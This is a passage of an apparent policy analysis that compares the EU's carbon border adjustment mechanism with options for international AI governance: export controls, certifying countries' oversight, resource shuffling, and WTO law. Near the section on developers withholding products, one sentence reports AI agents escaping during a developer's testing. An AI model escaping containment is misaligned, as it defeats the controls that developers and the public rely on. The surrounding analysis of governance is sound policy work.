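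Officials also depend heavily on what developers tell them. In November several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as compute and test results. Their letter, which Uuk summarises, also asked the Commission to be ready to use measures as strong as fines and removal from the market.

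It is uncertain whether the Commission would do that to a popular American model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of Anton Leicht, a critic of this kind of regulation, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Nothing the Commission has done so far proves him wrong, since a request for information carries very little political risk.

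### How the United States and China control models going out

The country where a developer is based can act much faster. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back the release of GPT-5.6.

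*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the US advocacy group ARI, likewise calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. ARI wants the government to have the power to stop a dangerous model, but only under clear standards and a defined procedure. Developers need written conditions in order to prepare for them.

The episode shows that a government can withhold a model served through an API if it has authority over the company that runs the model. It also shows that the US government has the strongest leverage, because it can order an American developer to stop serving customers anywhere in the world, whereas the EU can cut off only customers within the EU.

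On 16 October, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. They would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

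Under the draft, a Chinese developer could sell the Hamburg shipping company API access from servers in China without a licence, but would need one to install a restricted model in a data centre in Frankfurt. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep the weights in China, since API customers don't receive them. The licence requirement could also make it harder for Chinese developers to train models at home and serve customers from data centres abroad, as SemiAnalysis expects them to do.

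The two governments have moved in opposite directions on controlling model weights. A month after the Chinese draft, BIS removed model weights from its list of controlled technologies. The Chinese commerce ministry gives preventing misuse as one of its aims, but the draft regulates where models go, as the American rules do for chips, so even excellent safety practices don't entitle a buyer to a restricted model.

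### A proposal to certify countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed linking import controls to export controls. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards and certify countries that met them. Its design would draw on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The proposal excludes military AI because Trager and colleagues expect agreement on it to be slower and harder.

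To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, it would issue three kinds of licence:

- **Models.** A developer would need a licence to build or release a frontier model above a set amount of training compute, such as 10²⁴ operations. It would describe the data, hardware and training method in advance, and the developer or an outside body would evaluate the risks.
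- **Developers.** A company would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres.** Operators with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for every chip they bought, and could not serve unlicensed developers or projects.

These thresholds were only examples, and the model threshold would now cover a great many models, since Heim and Koessler's figures imply that a training run of 10²⁴ operations costs only about $700,000. The data-centre threshold is less outdated. A thousand H200s come to about 15.8 million TPP, not far above the 12 million in the American rule of November 2026.

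National regulators would inspect developers in their own countries, and the IAIO would inspect the regulators, so developers could keep their secrets from foreign inspectors. A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself. The IAIO's staff might learn some secrets anyway, because writing good standards requires knowing how developers build models. Trager and colleagues consider this risk significant but caution against overstating it.

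Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to join. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country. They would also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries, though a certified country could still be denied an export licence.

Certification could itself require countries to enforce these restrictions. Normally, each member of an agreement would like the others to bear the losses from punishing an offender. Suppose a certified country wants to keep importing cheap robots from an uncertified neighbour. It can do so if enforcement is optional, leaving the other members to give up the trade. But if certification requires enforcement, the country would lose its own certificate and the other members would stop buying its AI goods. Governments could then avoid enforcing the rules only by agreeing with each other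 not to.

The condition makes the agreement stronger as long as the large markets stay in. Suppose a country earns $2 billion a year from exporting AI goods, spread across the world in proportion to market size, and meeting the standards costs it $1 billion. It gains by joining if members make up more than half the world market:

*members' share of the market × $2 billion > $1 billion*

If members have 65% of the market, certification protects $1.3 billion of the country's exports and is worth the cost. If a member with 20% of the market leaves, certification protects only $0.9 billion, and the country has a reason to leave too. If it does, the next country has less reason to stay. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a key state could set off such a cascade, and that the stronger agreement would be harder to launch.

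Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that even partial agreement among a few major players could be enough to begin, and that trade restrictions could then draw in others. They don't say who should move first if the major players can't agree.

The choice of founding members matters a great deal because the import rule depends on where developers trained the AI. If China had no certificate, other members would have to refuse a car that engineers in a certified Germany made with a Chinese AI model, even if the car met the highest standards. If the United States had no certificate either, members would also have to refuse goods made with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and might have very little left to trade. The group would struggle to apply the full rule without both countries, and if only one joined, the other would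 see the group as an alliance against it.

### What has happened to the idea since 2023

No such organisation exists, and few countries have laws that it could certify. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, without a frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were legally binding, and only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies that test models had the power to act on what they found.

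The United States would also have trouble qualifying. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but ARI argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Under the 2023 proposal, a country would have to show that it has such a requirement.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), which one of the proposal's co-authors later helped to lead, offers something like a first look at countries' readiness. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Most of the countries did fairly well on institutions and worse on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

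Chinese and British researchers jointly led the work, and the contributors included Huawei, Alibaba and the British Standards Institution. This suggests people from rival countries can agree on what to look for. But the assessment used only public information, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn readers not to treat it as a ranking. A certifier would have to go further and fail some countries, including powerful ones.

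Governments are still discussing international rules. Uuk describes a renewed EU push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, after the US midterm elections weakened President Trump. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter to EU leaders supports. The existing parts of the 2023 scheme are separate. The EU has a condition on selling models and the United States has controls on chips, but neither depends on a certificate of good oversight.

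### How far down a supply chain the rule could reach

A ban on goods made with uncertified AI is much harder to apply down a supply chain than a carbon charge, because one supplier's use of an uncertified model bars the whole product. If a mill makes a mistake about the carbon in one small part, the charge on the finished product changes by only a few cents.

Suppose a machine has parts from 50 suppliers, and each has a 2% chance of having used an uncertified model somewhere in its work. The chance that none of them did is

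*0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%*

With 200 suppliers it falls below 2%. Members would therefore have to ignore small amounts of AI or stop tracing its use at some point in the supply chain.

Trager and colleagues mention timber as a precedent, because certifiers can track wood from the forest to the shop. They add that techniques exist for marking digital files and showing that nobody has tampered with them. Such marks would help with a robot that carries a model, but less with the bicycle frame, since an engineer can copy its dimensions onto an unmarked drawing.

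EUbusiness reports that negotiators used three criteria to choose the 417 further products that CBAM would cover under the provisional deal of 1 December. Carbon-related costs had to make up at least 5% of a product's cost, imports had to supply at least 10% of the EU market, and emissions from making the product had to reach at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The cost criterion limits the extension to products where carbon prices could affect where companies produce. For example, suppose a storage rack contains a tonne of steel and costs €2,000. At 2.0 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel and €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the carbon cost is €160, or 8% of the rack's cost. For a €40,000 precision machine with the same amount of steel, the share is 0.4%, so the carbon cost would hardly influence where a company built it. Most products on the list are industrial goods, and steel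 and aluminium make up almost 80% of their content on average.

| Criterion for carbon | Nearest equivalent for AI | Could officials apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon costs at least 5% of the product's cost | Cost of AI safety rules as a share of the product's cost | In principle, from company accounts, but very few products would qualify |
| Imports at least 10% of the EU market | The same | Yes for goods, roughly for API sales, hardly at all for downloads |
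| Emissions of at least 150,000 tonnes | Total danger from the AI used | No, because danger has no common unit |

It would be tempting to replace carbon costs with the money a manufacturer spends on AI, but that is the wrong comparison. Leakage depends on the extra cost that regulation imposes, so the equivalent is what safety rules add to the product's cost:

*safety share of product cost = AI share of product cost × safety share of AI cost*

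In the invented examples below, safety practices account for 4% of the cost of AI.

| Product | AI share of product cost | Safety share of product cost |
|---|---|---|
| Online service built on a model | 50% | 2% |
| Warehouse robot | 10% | 0.4% |
| Drug designed with AI | 1% | 0.04% |

All of these products are well below 5%. At these costs, even the model by itself would be at only 4%. Safety practices would have to make up 10% of the cost of AI for the online service to reach 5%. By the EU's test, there is little reason to fear that a robot maker would move abroad just to use AI from a less regulated country. A border rule on goods would have to be justified by the danger of the AI, which the cost criterion doesn't measure. For example, a drug company might spend very little on a model that could also help someone design a poison.

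The import criterion is easy to apply to robots because they have customs codes, but it shows that people trade robots without showing anything about the AI inside them.

The threshold of 150,000 tonnes of emissions works because small amounts of carbon add up. At 2.0 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel, a product made entirely of the Indian coil would reach the threshold at 75,000 tonnes of steel a year. Harmless uses of AI don't add up to a dangerous one, so a high total of uses or compute wouldn't identify the products that most need checking.

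Governments could instead choose which goods to cover by what the AI in them does. A short list might include robots, vehicles, medical devices and industrial control systems that contain a model. Inspectors can examine these products, and governments already test many of them for safety. The importer would declare which model the product contained, and the authorities would check that the model's developer met the standard. Goods that AI only helped to design, such as bicycle frames and drugs, would stay outside the border rule. This would leave a large gap that officials have no practical way to close.

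Silva (2026), in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, reports that the CBAM deal also includes a conditional "emergency brake" for when prices spike. An AI rule might need a similar feature. If hospitals depended on a device whose model lost its approval, a sudden ban could harm patients before anyone found a replacement. A government could let hospitals keep using the devices they already had while it stopped new sales, but it would have to decide in advance which faults were too dangerous for continued use.

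## Whether border conditions lead other countries to adopt the standard

A charge on imported steel can help the climate by stopping production from moving to countries with weaker rules and by leading those countries to adopt stricter ones. The EU could achieve only the first, and India would then go on making most of its steel as before. The second effect matters more for AI, because the EU has few frontier developers to lose and a safety condition would mainly aim to change what developers do in the United States and China.

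### How much production carbon prices have driven abroad

Economists have looked for carbon leakage since the EU's carbon market opened and have found little. Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz (2024), in *The European Union’s CBAM*, review this research and attribute the result largely to low carbon prices and free allowances. Factories that moved abroad in those years did so mostly for cheaper labour and energy. At least one study found contrary evidence. Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *The global effects of carbon border adjustment mechanisms*, cite research on French firms' import records showing that carbon taxes at home encouraged imports from places without them.

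With free allocation due to end, the past is a poor guide, so researchers rely on simulations.

Clausing and colleagues simulate the world's steel and aluminium trade from data on 892 steel mills and 153 aluminium smelters. They charge $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide in the EU and the UK and nothing elsewhere, and each plant sells wherever it earns more after paying the charge. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026) describes a broader simulation that covers 56 sectors and 43 countries and uses the same price in the EU. The table shows how much of the domestic cut in emissions reappears abroad in each simulation.

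| Simulation | Leakage without a border charge | Leakage with one | Global cut without a border charge | Global cut with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel and aluminium, EU and UK | 15% | 9% | 80 million tonnes | 83 million tonnes |
| 56 sectors, EU | 40% | 15% | 305 million tonnes | 399 million tonnes |

The second simulation finds more leakage partly because it includes fuel markets. When Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more. Mehling and colleagues point out that a border charge does little to reduce this kind of leakage, which some research suggests is the largest kind.

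The steel and aluminium model is limited in a different way because it holds each plant's capacity fixed. An Indian mill can produce more, but nobody can close a steelworks in Germany and build one in India, which is the kind of leakage politicians worry about most. Both simulations support the claim that a border charge reduces leakage, but the estimated improvement in the global result is 5% in one and 31% in the other, and neither could use data from a period when importers were paying.

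### Carbon pricing since the EU proposed CBAM

The argument that border conditions lead other countries to adopt the standard starts with the credit the EU gives for carbon prices paid abroad. Resources for the Future's *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* gives the example of Mozambique, which sent more than 95% of its aluminium exports to the EU in 2019. If the EU charges for the carbon in that aluminium, Mozambique can impose the same charge itself and keep the money, leaving its smelters no worse off than under the EU charge.

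Carbon pricing has spread since the EU first announced its plan for a carbon border charge in 2019. Resources for the Future counts 57 schemes in operation or scheduled that year and 75 in operation by May 2024. Because the 2019 count includes schemes that had not started, the number in operation grew by somewhat more than these figures show. The organization also lists 44 advances in carbon pricing or border charges across 37 countries between January 2019 and July 2024, though some were only discussions that no official source had confirmed. Media coverage of the subject roughly quadrupled in places that had no carbon price in 2019, excluding the United States.

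None of this proves that CBAM was the cause, and Resources for the Future accepts that countries may have had many reasons. The World Bank alone had spent well over $100 million helping governments prepare for carbon pricing, and some of that work may have succeeded. A government that already wanted a carbon price also had a reason to cite CBAM, because it could blame the EU for an unpopular tax.

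*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, offers a better test because it uses observed behaviour rather than a simulation. It covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 and finds that those selling more CBAM goods to the EU became more likely to adopt carbon pricing after 2019. Each extra percentage point of exposure raised the probability by about 2%, with the effect concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. A worldwide trend towards carbon pricing couldn't explain this result. But countries that trade heavily with the EU often have other ties to it. Ukraine and Georgia are among the countries most exposed to CBAM, and both want to join the EU, which would require them to join its carbon market anyway.

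Some governments have themselves linked their carbon pricing to CBAM. Mehling and colleagues quote Turkey's economic programme for 2024 to 2026, which promised a carbon market compatible with CBAM. Taiwan's 2023 climate law included both a carbon price and a border charge. These documents strongly suggest that CBAM made some difference.

These policies could cover a large share of emissions without cutting them much, because a scheme can cover a steelworks and charge it almost nothing. Mehling and colleagues calculate that new and planned schemes in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam, together with China's extension of its carbon market to industry, could cover a further 12.5% of global emissions, compared with at most 0.6% for CBAM itself. But Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, expects Chinese exporters to get very small deductions from the CBAM charge for the carbon price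 they pay at home, because China gives away so many permits. Uruguay created its carbon price by converting existing taxes.

Simulation results are mixed on whether other countries would gain by taxing carbon. Clausing and colleagues conclude that CBAM encourages regulation abroad only in the sense that it reduces the loss from regulating. In their model, the countries outside still lose on balance if they all start taxing carbon. Aluminium in lower-income countries is an exception, with a gain of up to $1 billion. Taxing carbon could also become worthwhile if governments valued the reduction in their own emissions. If China had joined the EU and the UK, a value of $10 a tonne would be enough for the other higher-income countries.

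In the Potsdam simulation, each country decides separately whether to adopt the EU's carbon price. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do, which raises the global emissions cut from 399 to 691 million tonnes. Canada and South Korea already had carbon prices before the EU proposed CBAM, so in the simulation they are raising an existing price rather than introducing one. China joins only if the price is below $20 a tonne, about a quarter of what a CBAM certificate costs.

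If CBAM were extended to Norway and Iceland, so that they also charged for imports, their factories would gain protection from foreign rivals. The extension would not lead either government to adopt a carbon price, because both countries already belong to the EU's carbon market.

### Resource shuffling

An exporter can also reduce its CBAM bill without cutting emissions. It can send its cleanest output to the EU and sell the rest elsewhere, a practice called resource shuffling.

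Suppose a company owns two mills that each make a million tonnes of steel a year. One emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the other emits 3. European customers at first buy half a million tonnes from each mill, and customers in the company's home country buy the rest.

| | Emissions in steel sold to the EU | Emissions in steel sold at home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shuffling | 2 million tonnes | 2 million tonnes | 4 million tonnes |
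| After shuffling | 1 million tonnes | 3 million tonnes | 4 million tonnes |

The emissions in Europe's imports halve, and the atmosphere gets exactly as much carbon dioxide as before.

Neder estimates that Chinese exporters would pay €1,385 million a year in CBAM fees by 2034 if their goods had China's average emissions, but only €303 million if the cleanest goods went to Europe. Since European steel prices should also rise, the exporters could end up €147 million better off than without CBAM. This would require little clean steel, because the flat steel China sells to the EU under CBAM is only 0.8% of what it makes.

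India has less room to redirect cleaner steel to the EU, but it could still save a lot. *India's EU carbon levy bill less than average emissions suggest* (Pandiello, 2026) reports an estimate by the think tank Sandbag that doing so would cut the yearly charge from €762 million to €407 million. Sandbag (2026) puts the cost at €79 million once it also counts higher European prices. Sandbag's Adrien Assous told S&P Global that this requires clean mills that have good emissions records and are near a port. He thought flat steel met these conditions but was less sure about long products, such as bars and beams.

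These are projections, but firm-level data from India already show a similar pattern. *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade* found that high-emission steel companies cut their exports to the EU during the period when importers only had to report emissions, while low-emission companies maintained theirs. The EU wanted European buyers to choose cleaner steel, but shuffling would begin the same way, because high-emission mills that lose European customers may find others.

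The European Commission knew about shuffling when it proposed CBAM. According to Mehling and colleagues, the Commission's impact assessment cited an estimate that shuffling could affect up to 80% of the goods covered, but left shuffling out of the main modelling because it was too uncertain. California has had a similar charge on imported electricity for years, and research there suggests that avoidance eliminated most of the environmental benefit.

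Shuffling, or sending only steel from clean mills to countries that charge for carbon, gets harder as more countries adopt a charge, because the clean mills eventually run out of capacity. A steelmaker that wants to sell to all of these countries then has to build more clean mills or clean up its old ones.

An AI developer could meet the border conditions by getting one model certified for export while running an uncertified one at home. Limited capacity would not prevent this, because the developer can copy the certified model's weights for every foreign market that requires certification. This would work until the developer's home government joined the scheme, no matter how many other countries had joined.

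Some safety practices are harder than others to limit to exported models. A developer can choose to test only the models it exports, but it can't easily protect one model from theft while leaving another in the same building unprotected. Conditions on the whole company would therefore leave less room for shuffling than conditions on a model, and certifying the home country, as Trager and colleagues proposed, would leave less still. Resources for the Future describes the drawback of the national approach for carbon, which is that a clean company gets little reward for being cleaner than its neighbours unless it can prove its own emissions figure. Once companies can do that, some shuffling returns.

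### The objections from India, South Africa and China

*The EU CBAM's real impact on India* (Assous, 2026) reports that India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called CBAM an arbitrary trade barrier in 2024. The commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said it violated the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle of UN climate agreements, every country should act on climate change, but rich countries, which caused more of it, should do more. CBAM charges the same rate for a tonne of carbon dioxide whether it comes from Canada or Mozambique.

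South Africa has repeatedly objected that the EU acted alone. In 2023 it joined Brazil, India and China in asking that year's UN climate summit to discuss "unilateral and coercive" trade measures. The dispute continued at the 2025 summit in Brazil, and Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) covered it again before the 2026 summit. On 2 December 2026, a day after the deal to extend CBAM to more products, China's commerce ministry began asking companies for their views. Yicai Global's *China Seeks Public Feedback on Impact of EU Expansion* (2026) reports that one question is whether CBAM breaks international trade rules.

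CBAM is also only one of several EU rules that exporters must meet. Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) groups it with requirements on deforestation, product standards and companies' oversight of their suppliers. Together, these rules make selling in Europe more expensive and leave poorer countries less freedom to industrialise as richer ones did.

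The EU replies that it treats foreign and domestic producers alike, gives credit for carbon prices paid abroad and costs poor countries very little. The evidence mostly supports the last point for whole economies:

- Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), in *The EU’s CBAM*, a European Central Bank working paper, estimate a cost of at most 1.2% of any country's exports to the EU, though the effect on iron, steel and aluminium could be sizeable.
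- PTI's *CBAM to cost India 0.03 pc of GDP* (2025) reports a model in which India loses 0.02% to 0.03% of its GDP between 2026 and 2030, and avoids most of that by taxing carbon itself.
- Clausing and colleagues find that steel and aluminium plants in poorer countries are no dirtier on average than those in richer ones. Mozambique's smelters run largely on hydropower and could gain customers.

Average figures can obscure the effect on small exporters. A mill has to pay for measurement and verification however little it sells, and Neder calculates that for Chinese flat steel in 2026 this is worthwhile only above about 550 tonnes a year. Below that, using the punitive default value costs less than documenting actual emissions. *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026) describes small Indian companies facing new compliance costs and weaker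 European demand.

The EU also keeps the revenue. Mehling and colleagues note that it planned to spend the money on administration and repaying its pandemic debts, and that sending some of it to the affected countries would have answered part of the complaint. Resources for the Future suggests that the carbon price a country needs for an exemption should depend on its income, for example $75 a tonne for advanced economies and $25 for low-income emerging ones. It thinks this would be easiest under a broad international agreement.

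If CBAM costs India 0.03% of its GDP, that supports the EU's defence that it is hardly oppressive, but a cost that small also gives India little reason to change its climate policy.

Many of these objections would apply to AI. Most countries have no frontier developer and would have no say in a standard written by the United States or the EU, even though it could determine which chips and models they can get. Trager and colleagues would give both these countries and those with frontier developers seats on the governing board. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, which keeps powerful countries involved but would not satisfy a government that objects to their power.

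### Climate clubs and the size of the penalty

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a much blunter penalty in 2015. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff was meant to address the free-rider problem: a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so each would rather let others make the cuts. In his model, voluntary agreements achieved little, while a fairly small tariff could sustain a large club.

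A country gains by joining if

**L + B > C**

where L is what it would lose to the tariff by staying out, B is the benefit to itself of meeting the standard, and C is the cost of meeting it.

Suppose a country exports $100 billion of goods to the club each year, including $5 billion of steel and aluminium, and meeting the standard would cost it a net $2 billion. A carbon charge equal to 20% of the value of its metal would cost it at most $1 billion, so it would stay out. A 3% tariff on all its exports to the club would cost it $3 billion if it bore the full amount, which would make joining worthwhile. But exporters seldom bear the full amount. Resources for the Future notes that studies of recent US tariffs on Chinese goods did not find that they lowered the prices Chinese sellers received, so American buyers paid the tariffs. If the country in the example bore only half the tariff, it would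 lose $1.5 billion and stay out.

The members must also be willing to impose the penalty. CBAM gives the EU a financial reason to do so, because the EU collects money from it. Clausing and colleagues find that at carbon prices below $25 a tonne, the EU and the UK are better off even before counting climate benefits. A penalty that mainly hurt European consumers would be harder to maintain, especially if the other side retaliated.

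Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) describes CBAM as a unilateral version of a climate club. The EU didn't have to negotiate with anyone, but the penalty is weaker and applies only to certain goods. CBAM is fairer to individual companies, since a clean mill pays little wherever it is. Under Nordhaus's tariff, a clean mill would pay the same as a dirty one until its government joined the club.

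The formula is more encouraging for AI than for carbon in one respect. Most of the benefit of cutting a tonne of carbon goes to other countries, but a country whose developers secure their model weights and contain their AI agents also protects its own companies. B, the country's own benefit, is therefore larger, and a government that believed in the danger might need only a little trade pressure to adopt the standard.

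C is also larger, because a government may think that accepting the standard would make it lose a lead over a rival or expose its developers' secrets. No plausible tariff would outweigh these concerns for the United States or China. Losing access to advanced chips might, but that loss shrinks as Huawei's output grows. The best guide available may be the Potsdam simulation, in which China joined when the club asked for little. An AI club that wanted China as a founding member would probably have to begin with modest demands, such as incident reports and protection against theft.

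### Certification in aviation and finance

For decades, countries have made access to their aviation markets depend on how well foreign governments supervise their airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and audits that supervision. It can't ground airlines, but countries can act on its standards. Trager and colleagues describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether a foreign regulator meets them. If the regulator doesn't, the FAA can prohibit that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as the international ones.

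The FAA judges a country's regulator rather than each aircraft, which closely resembles jurisdictional certification. But aviation has advantages that AI lacks. A country can easily keep a plane out because the plane has to land somewhere. Crashes are also easy to recognise, and the unsafe airline's own passengers and crew are among the victims. Flying has become much safer, but aircraft and training have improved too, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of exclusion contributed.

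The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and evaluates whether countries meet them. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on public "grey" and "black" lists, which make foreign banks more cautious about doing business there. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012.

The figure measures what the FATF calls technical compliance, which mostly means having the right laws and institutions, whether or not anyone uses them. A country can count as compliant if it makes banks report suspicious payments and creates an office to receive the reports, even if the office never reads them. The FATF assesses effectiveness separately, against 11 outcomes, and acknowledged in its 2022 review that many countries still had serious trouble acting on their laws. The rise also doesn't measure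 how much less money criminals launder, or how many countries would have passed the same laws without the lists.

The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would assess outcomes in a similar way. It would need to, because outside pressure seems to get laws passed more reliably than it gets them enforced. China has a carbon market but gives away most of the permits, and a government could likewise pass a strict law on frontier models, appoint inspectors and never send them into a laboratory.

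The proposal also cites a study of international treaties, which found that most failed to produce their intended effects but those with a trade component did much better. This is encouraging, though governments may sign trade agreements mainly to do things they already want to do.

### Whether AI developers would move or withhold products

A company that dislikes a safety rule may move its work to another country or keep its product out of the market, depending on how the government writes the rule. A law that applies to research done in California gives a developer a reason to leave the state. A condition on selling in Europe applies wherever the developer is based, so the developer can't avoid it by moving but can by not selling there.

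Companies have withheld AI products from Europe several times:

- **OpenAI** blocked ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023, after the privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check.
- **Google** postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, and launched it the following month.
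- **Apple** held back a set of AI features from European iPhones in 2024, citing EU competition law, and released most of them in spring 2025.
- **Meta** declined in 2024 to offer its new image-reading Llama models in the EU, and wrote a licence that gave no rights in them to people and companies based there.

The first three companies came back within a year. OpenAI changed its product within a month for Italy, which has about 59 million people, so even a medium-sized market can have some leverage. Meta's case is less encouraging because it gave the models away for free and so lost little by excluding Europeans.

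These disputes concerned privacy and competition, not safety, and four cases are far too few to estimate how often a safety rule would lead a company to withdraw a product. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the risk of withdrawal. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

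The evidence on relocation is thinner. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but American restrictions on investment and chips seem a more likely reason than any safety rule. Opponents of California's frontier AI bills warned that developers would leave. The state has since passed a law, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This is weak evidence, because the law requires little that large developers were not already doing. A stricter law might lead developers to leave, though they would have to weigh the savings against losing staff who don't want to move.

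If a developer withholds a model from the EU, the condition still partly works, because fewer Europeans will use a model that failed the standard. But it doesn't make the model safer, and it wouldn't protect a European company from agents that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in July.

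## What trade law allows

If a government made foreign AI developers meet safety conditions, some would call it protectionism, as Indian ministers have done with CBAM. Whether such a complaint succeeded would depend mainly on the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members include the United States, China and the EU. None of these agreements has rules written for carbon charges or AI, so lawyers have to argue from general rules, most of them in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods.

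### The main rules and exceptions

Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a WTO member that gives an advantage to one country's goods must give the same advantage to "like" goods from every other member. The EU can't charge less on Canadian steel than on Indian steel just because it has better relations with Canada. Under the national treatment rule, a member must treat imports no worse than like domestic goods. Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, lists two more rules. Members may not set customs duties above the maximum they have promised, and they generally may not restrict trade through quotas, bans or licences. The rule on restrictions also covers exports, so it applies to export controls on chips.

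A measure that breaks one of these rules is still lawful if the government relying on an exception proves that the measure qualifies for it. GATT's Article XX allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" and measures to conserve natural resources that can run out. Its opening paragraph, the chapeau, bars governments from applying such a measure as a disguised restriction on trade or in a way that discriminates unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail". Article XXI contains a separate exception for national security.

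Rules about how a good was made are harder to defend than rules about the good itself. WTO judges decide whether two goods are alike by comparing their physical properties, uses, customs codes and appeal to customers. In 2001 they let France keep its ban on asbestos building materials, partly because asbestos fibres make the materials more dangerous than the substitutes. Steel coils from a clean mill and a dirty one are identical, so a higher charge on the dirty mill's coil treats like goods differently and probably needs an exception. Production rules are also meant to change what happens in factories that another government regulates.

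Such a rule can survive a WTO challenge, as the *US–Shrimp* case showed. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that didn't require fishing boats to use a device that lets sea turtles escape from the nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, accepted that turtles were a natural resource worth conserving but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban. It had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and had refused even shrimp caught with the right device if the country lacked American certification. The United States then agreed to accept foreign programmes "comparable in effectiveness", and the Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001.

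### The legal case for CBAM

The EU argues that imports bear the same carbon cost as EU goods. If so, CBAM satisfies national treatment and is not a disguised customs duty. The price of certificates follows the price of allowances, and importers get a deduction to match free allocation. But *Securing Compatibility of Carbon Border Adjustments* (Marín Durán, 2023) points out that an EU mill can buy allowances years ahead and sell any it doesn't need, while importers can't trade their certificates. An importer that can't get verified emissions figures also has to pay on a default value with a mark-up.

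The objection to default values has a precedent. The 1996 *US–Gasoline* case concerned a US rule that let domestic refiners measure their petrol against their own past record but held foreign refiners to a fixed standard. The United States argued that foreign data were too hard to check, but it lost the case. The EU is in a better position because it lets foreign mills use their actual figures. That defence weakens if mills can't find a verifier, and few of the EU's accreditation bodies have been open to applicants from outside the EU.

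The EU must also show that CBAM has an environmental aim. Boute (2024), in *Accounting for Carbon Pricing in Third Countries*, expects this to be fairly easy. But Russia told the WTO that the EU's policies "do not concern a genuine environmental measure", according to S&P Global. Marín Durán is less hostile, but observes that the EU's environmental goals are closely tied to worries about European industry losing business. The two are hard to separate because leakage involves both. The EU can cite simulations in which a border charge reduces leakage, but Russia can point to the lack of evidence for past leakage.

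The last premise is that CBAM doesn't discriminate without justification. It exempts Switzerland and three other countries. Boute cites the trade lawyers Venzke and Vidigal, who consider the exemption an advantage that other countries don't get. The EU can reply that producers in the exempt countries already pay its carbon price or an equivalent one, and that any country may link its carbon market to the EU's on the same terms. This is a reasonable answer for Switzerland, but a country without a carbon market can't link to the EU's.

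Marín Durán, by contrast, argues from the chapeau's phrase "the same conditions" that the EU could lawfully exempt the least-developed countries and small island states, because they did less to cause climate change and have less capacity to deal with it. On this reading, the EU could lawfully answer part of the political objection that CBAM treats rich and poor countries alike.

### Credit for regulation that sets no carbon price

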